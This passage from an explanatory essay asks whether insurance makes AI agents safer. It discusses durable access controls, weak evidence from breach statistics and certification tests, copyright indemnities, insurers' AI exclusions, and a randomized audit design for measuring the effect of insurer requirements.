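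Some safety measures last much longer than the products they protect. Companies used multi-factor authentication long before ransomware became common, and it still works against many attacks. A rule that an agent can never delete backups would remain useful after several changes of model. Insurers may therefore do more good by requiring a few simple limits on what agents can access than by trying to keep up with every new way agents fail.

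Choosing the right controls is still difficult unless an insurer has records from customers that had no losses as well as from those that did. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. The 97% figure would be weak evidence that access controls prevent breaches if 95% of the companies without a breach also lacked them.

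### What AI insurance has changed so far

No published study yet shows that insured AI systems cause fewer or smaller losses than similar uninsured ones. AI insurance is new, few businesses have it, and most claims from 2026 won't settle for years. Even the evidence that the insurance changes what businesses do comes mainly from people who sell it.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that small AI companies need insurance to win contracts with large customers, and must adopt safeguards to get insured. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC. Insurance could plausibly improve safety this way even if the discount for each safeguard were small, because a company that fails the insurer's checks could lose a whole contract. But the article gives no figures on how many companies changed their products or whether they had fewer failures afterward.

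In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over its Copilot tools. Within months, OpenAI, Adobe and others had made similar promises. Microsoft required customers to keep its content filters on, so the promise gave them a reason to use a safeguard. These promises are good evidence that AI companies will compete to offer financial protection, but not that they infringe fewer copyrights as a result.

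Trout and colleagues recommend discounts for AI safeguards, but the figures they cite, such as up to 25% for good security, come from cyber and nuclear insurance. There don't appear to be public figures on how many AI policyholders have received a discount or how large it was. The quarterly tests for AIUC-1 certification could provide more useful evidence if AIUC published how many agents failed their first test, what their owners changed, and whether the same agents did better the next quarter. A rising pass rate would still need to be compared with the errors agents make in actual use.

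For now, most insurers are influencing AI by refusing to cover it. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) reports that more than 60 American insurance groups had filed AI exclusions by November, though not all were using them. CSIS describes this as regulation by withdrawal, because insurers are removing cover instead of setting standards that customers could meet to keep it. An exclusion might make a business more careful, since it would have to pay for its agent's mistakes itself. But the business gets no advice on what to change, and many owners may not know the exclusion exists.

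An insurer could find out whether its requirements work by introducing them gradually. For example, it could audit the agents' permissions at a randomly chosen half of its customers this year and at the rest next year. At the first worked example's rate of 20 claims a year per 1,000 policies, it would need about 2,300 businesses in each group for an 80% chance of detecting within a year that audits had halved claims. Few AI insurers are likely to have that many customers yet. Several insurers could combine their results, or they could count errors in the agents' logs, which are far more common than claims and don't take years to appear.
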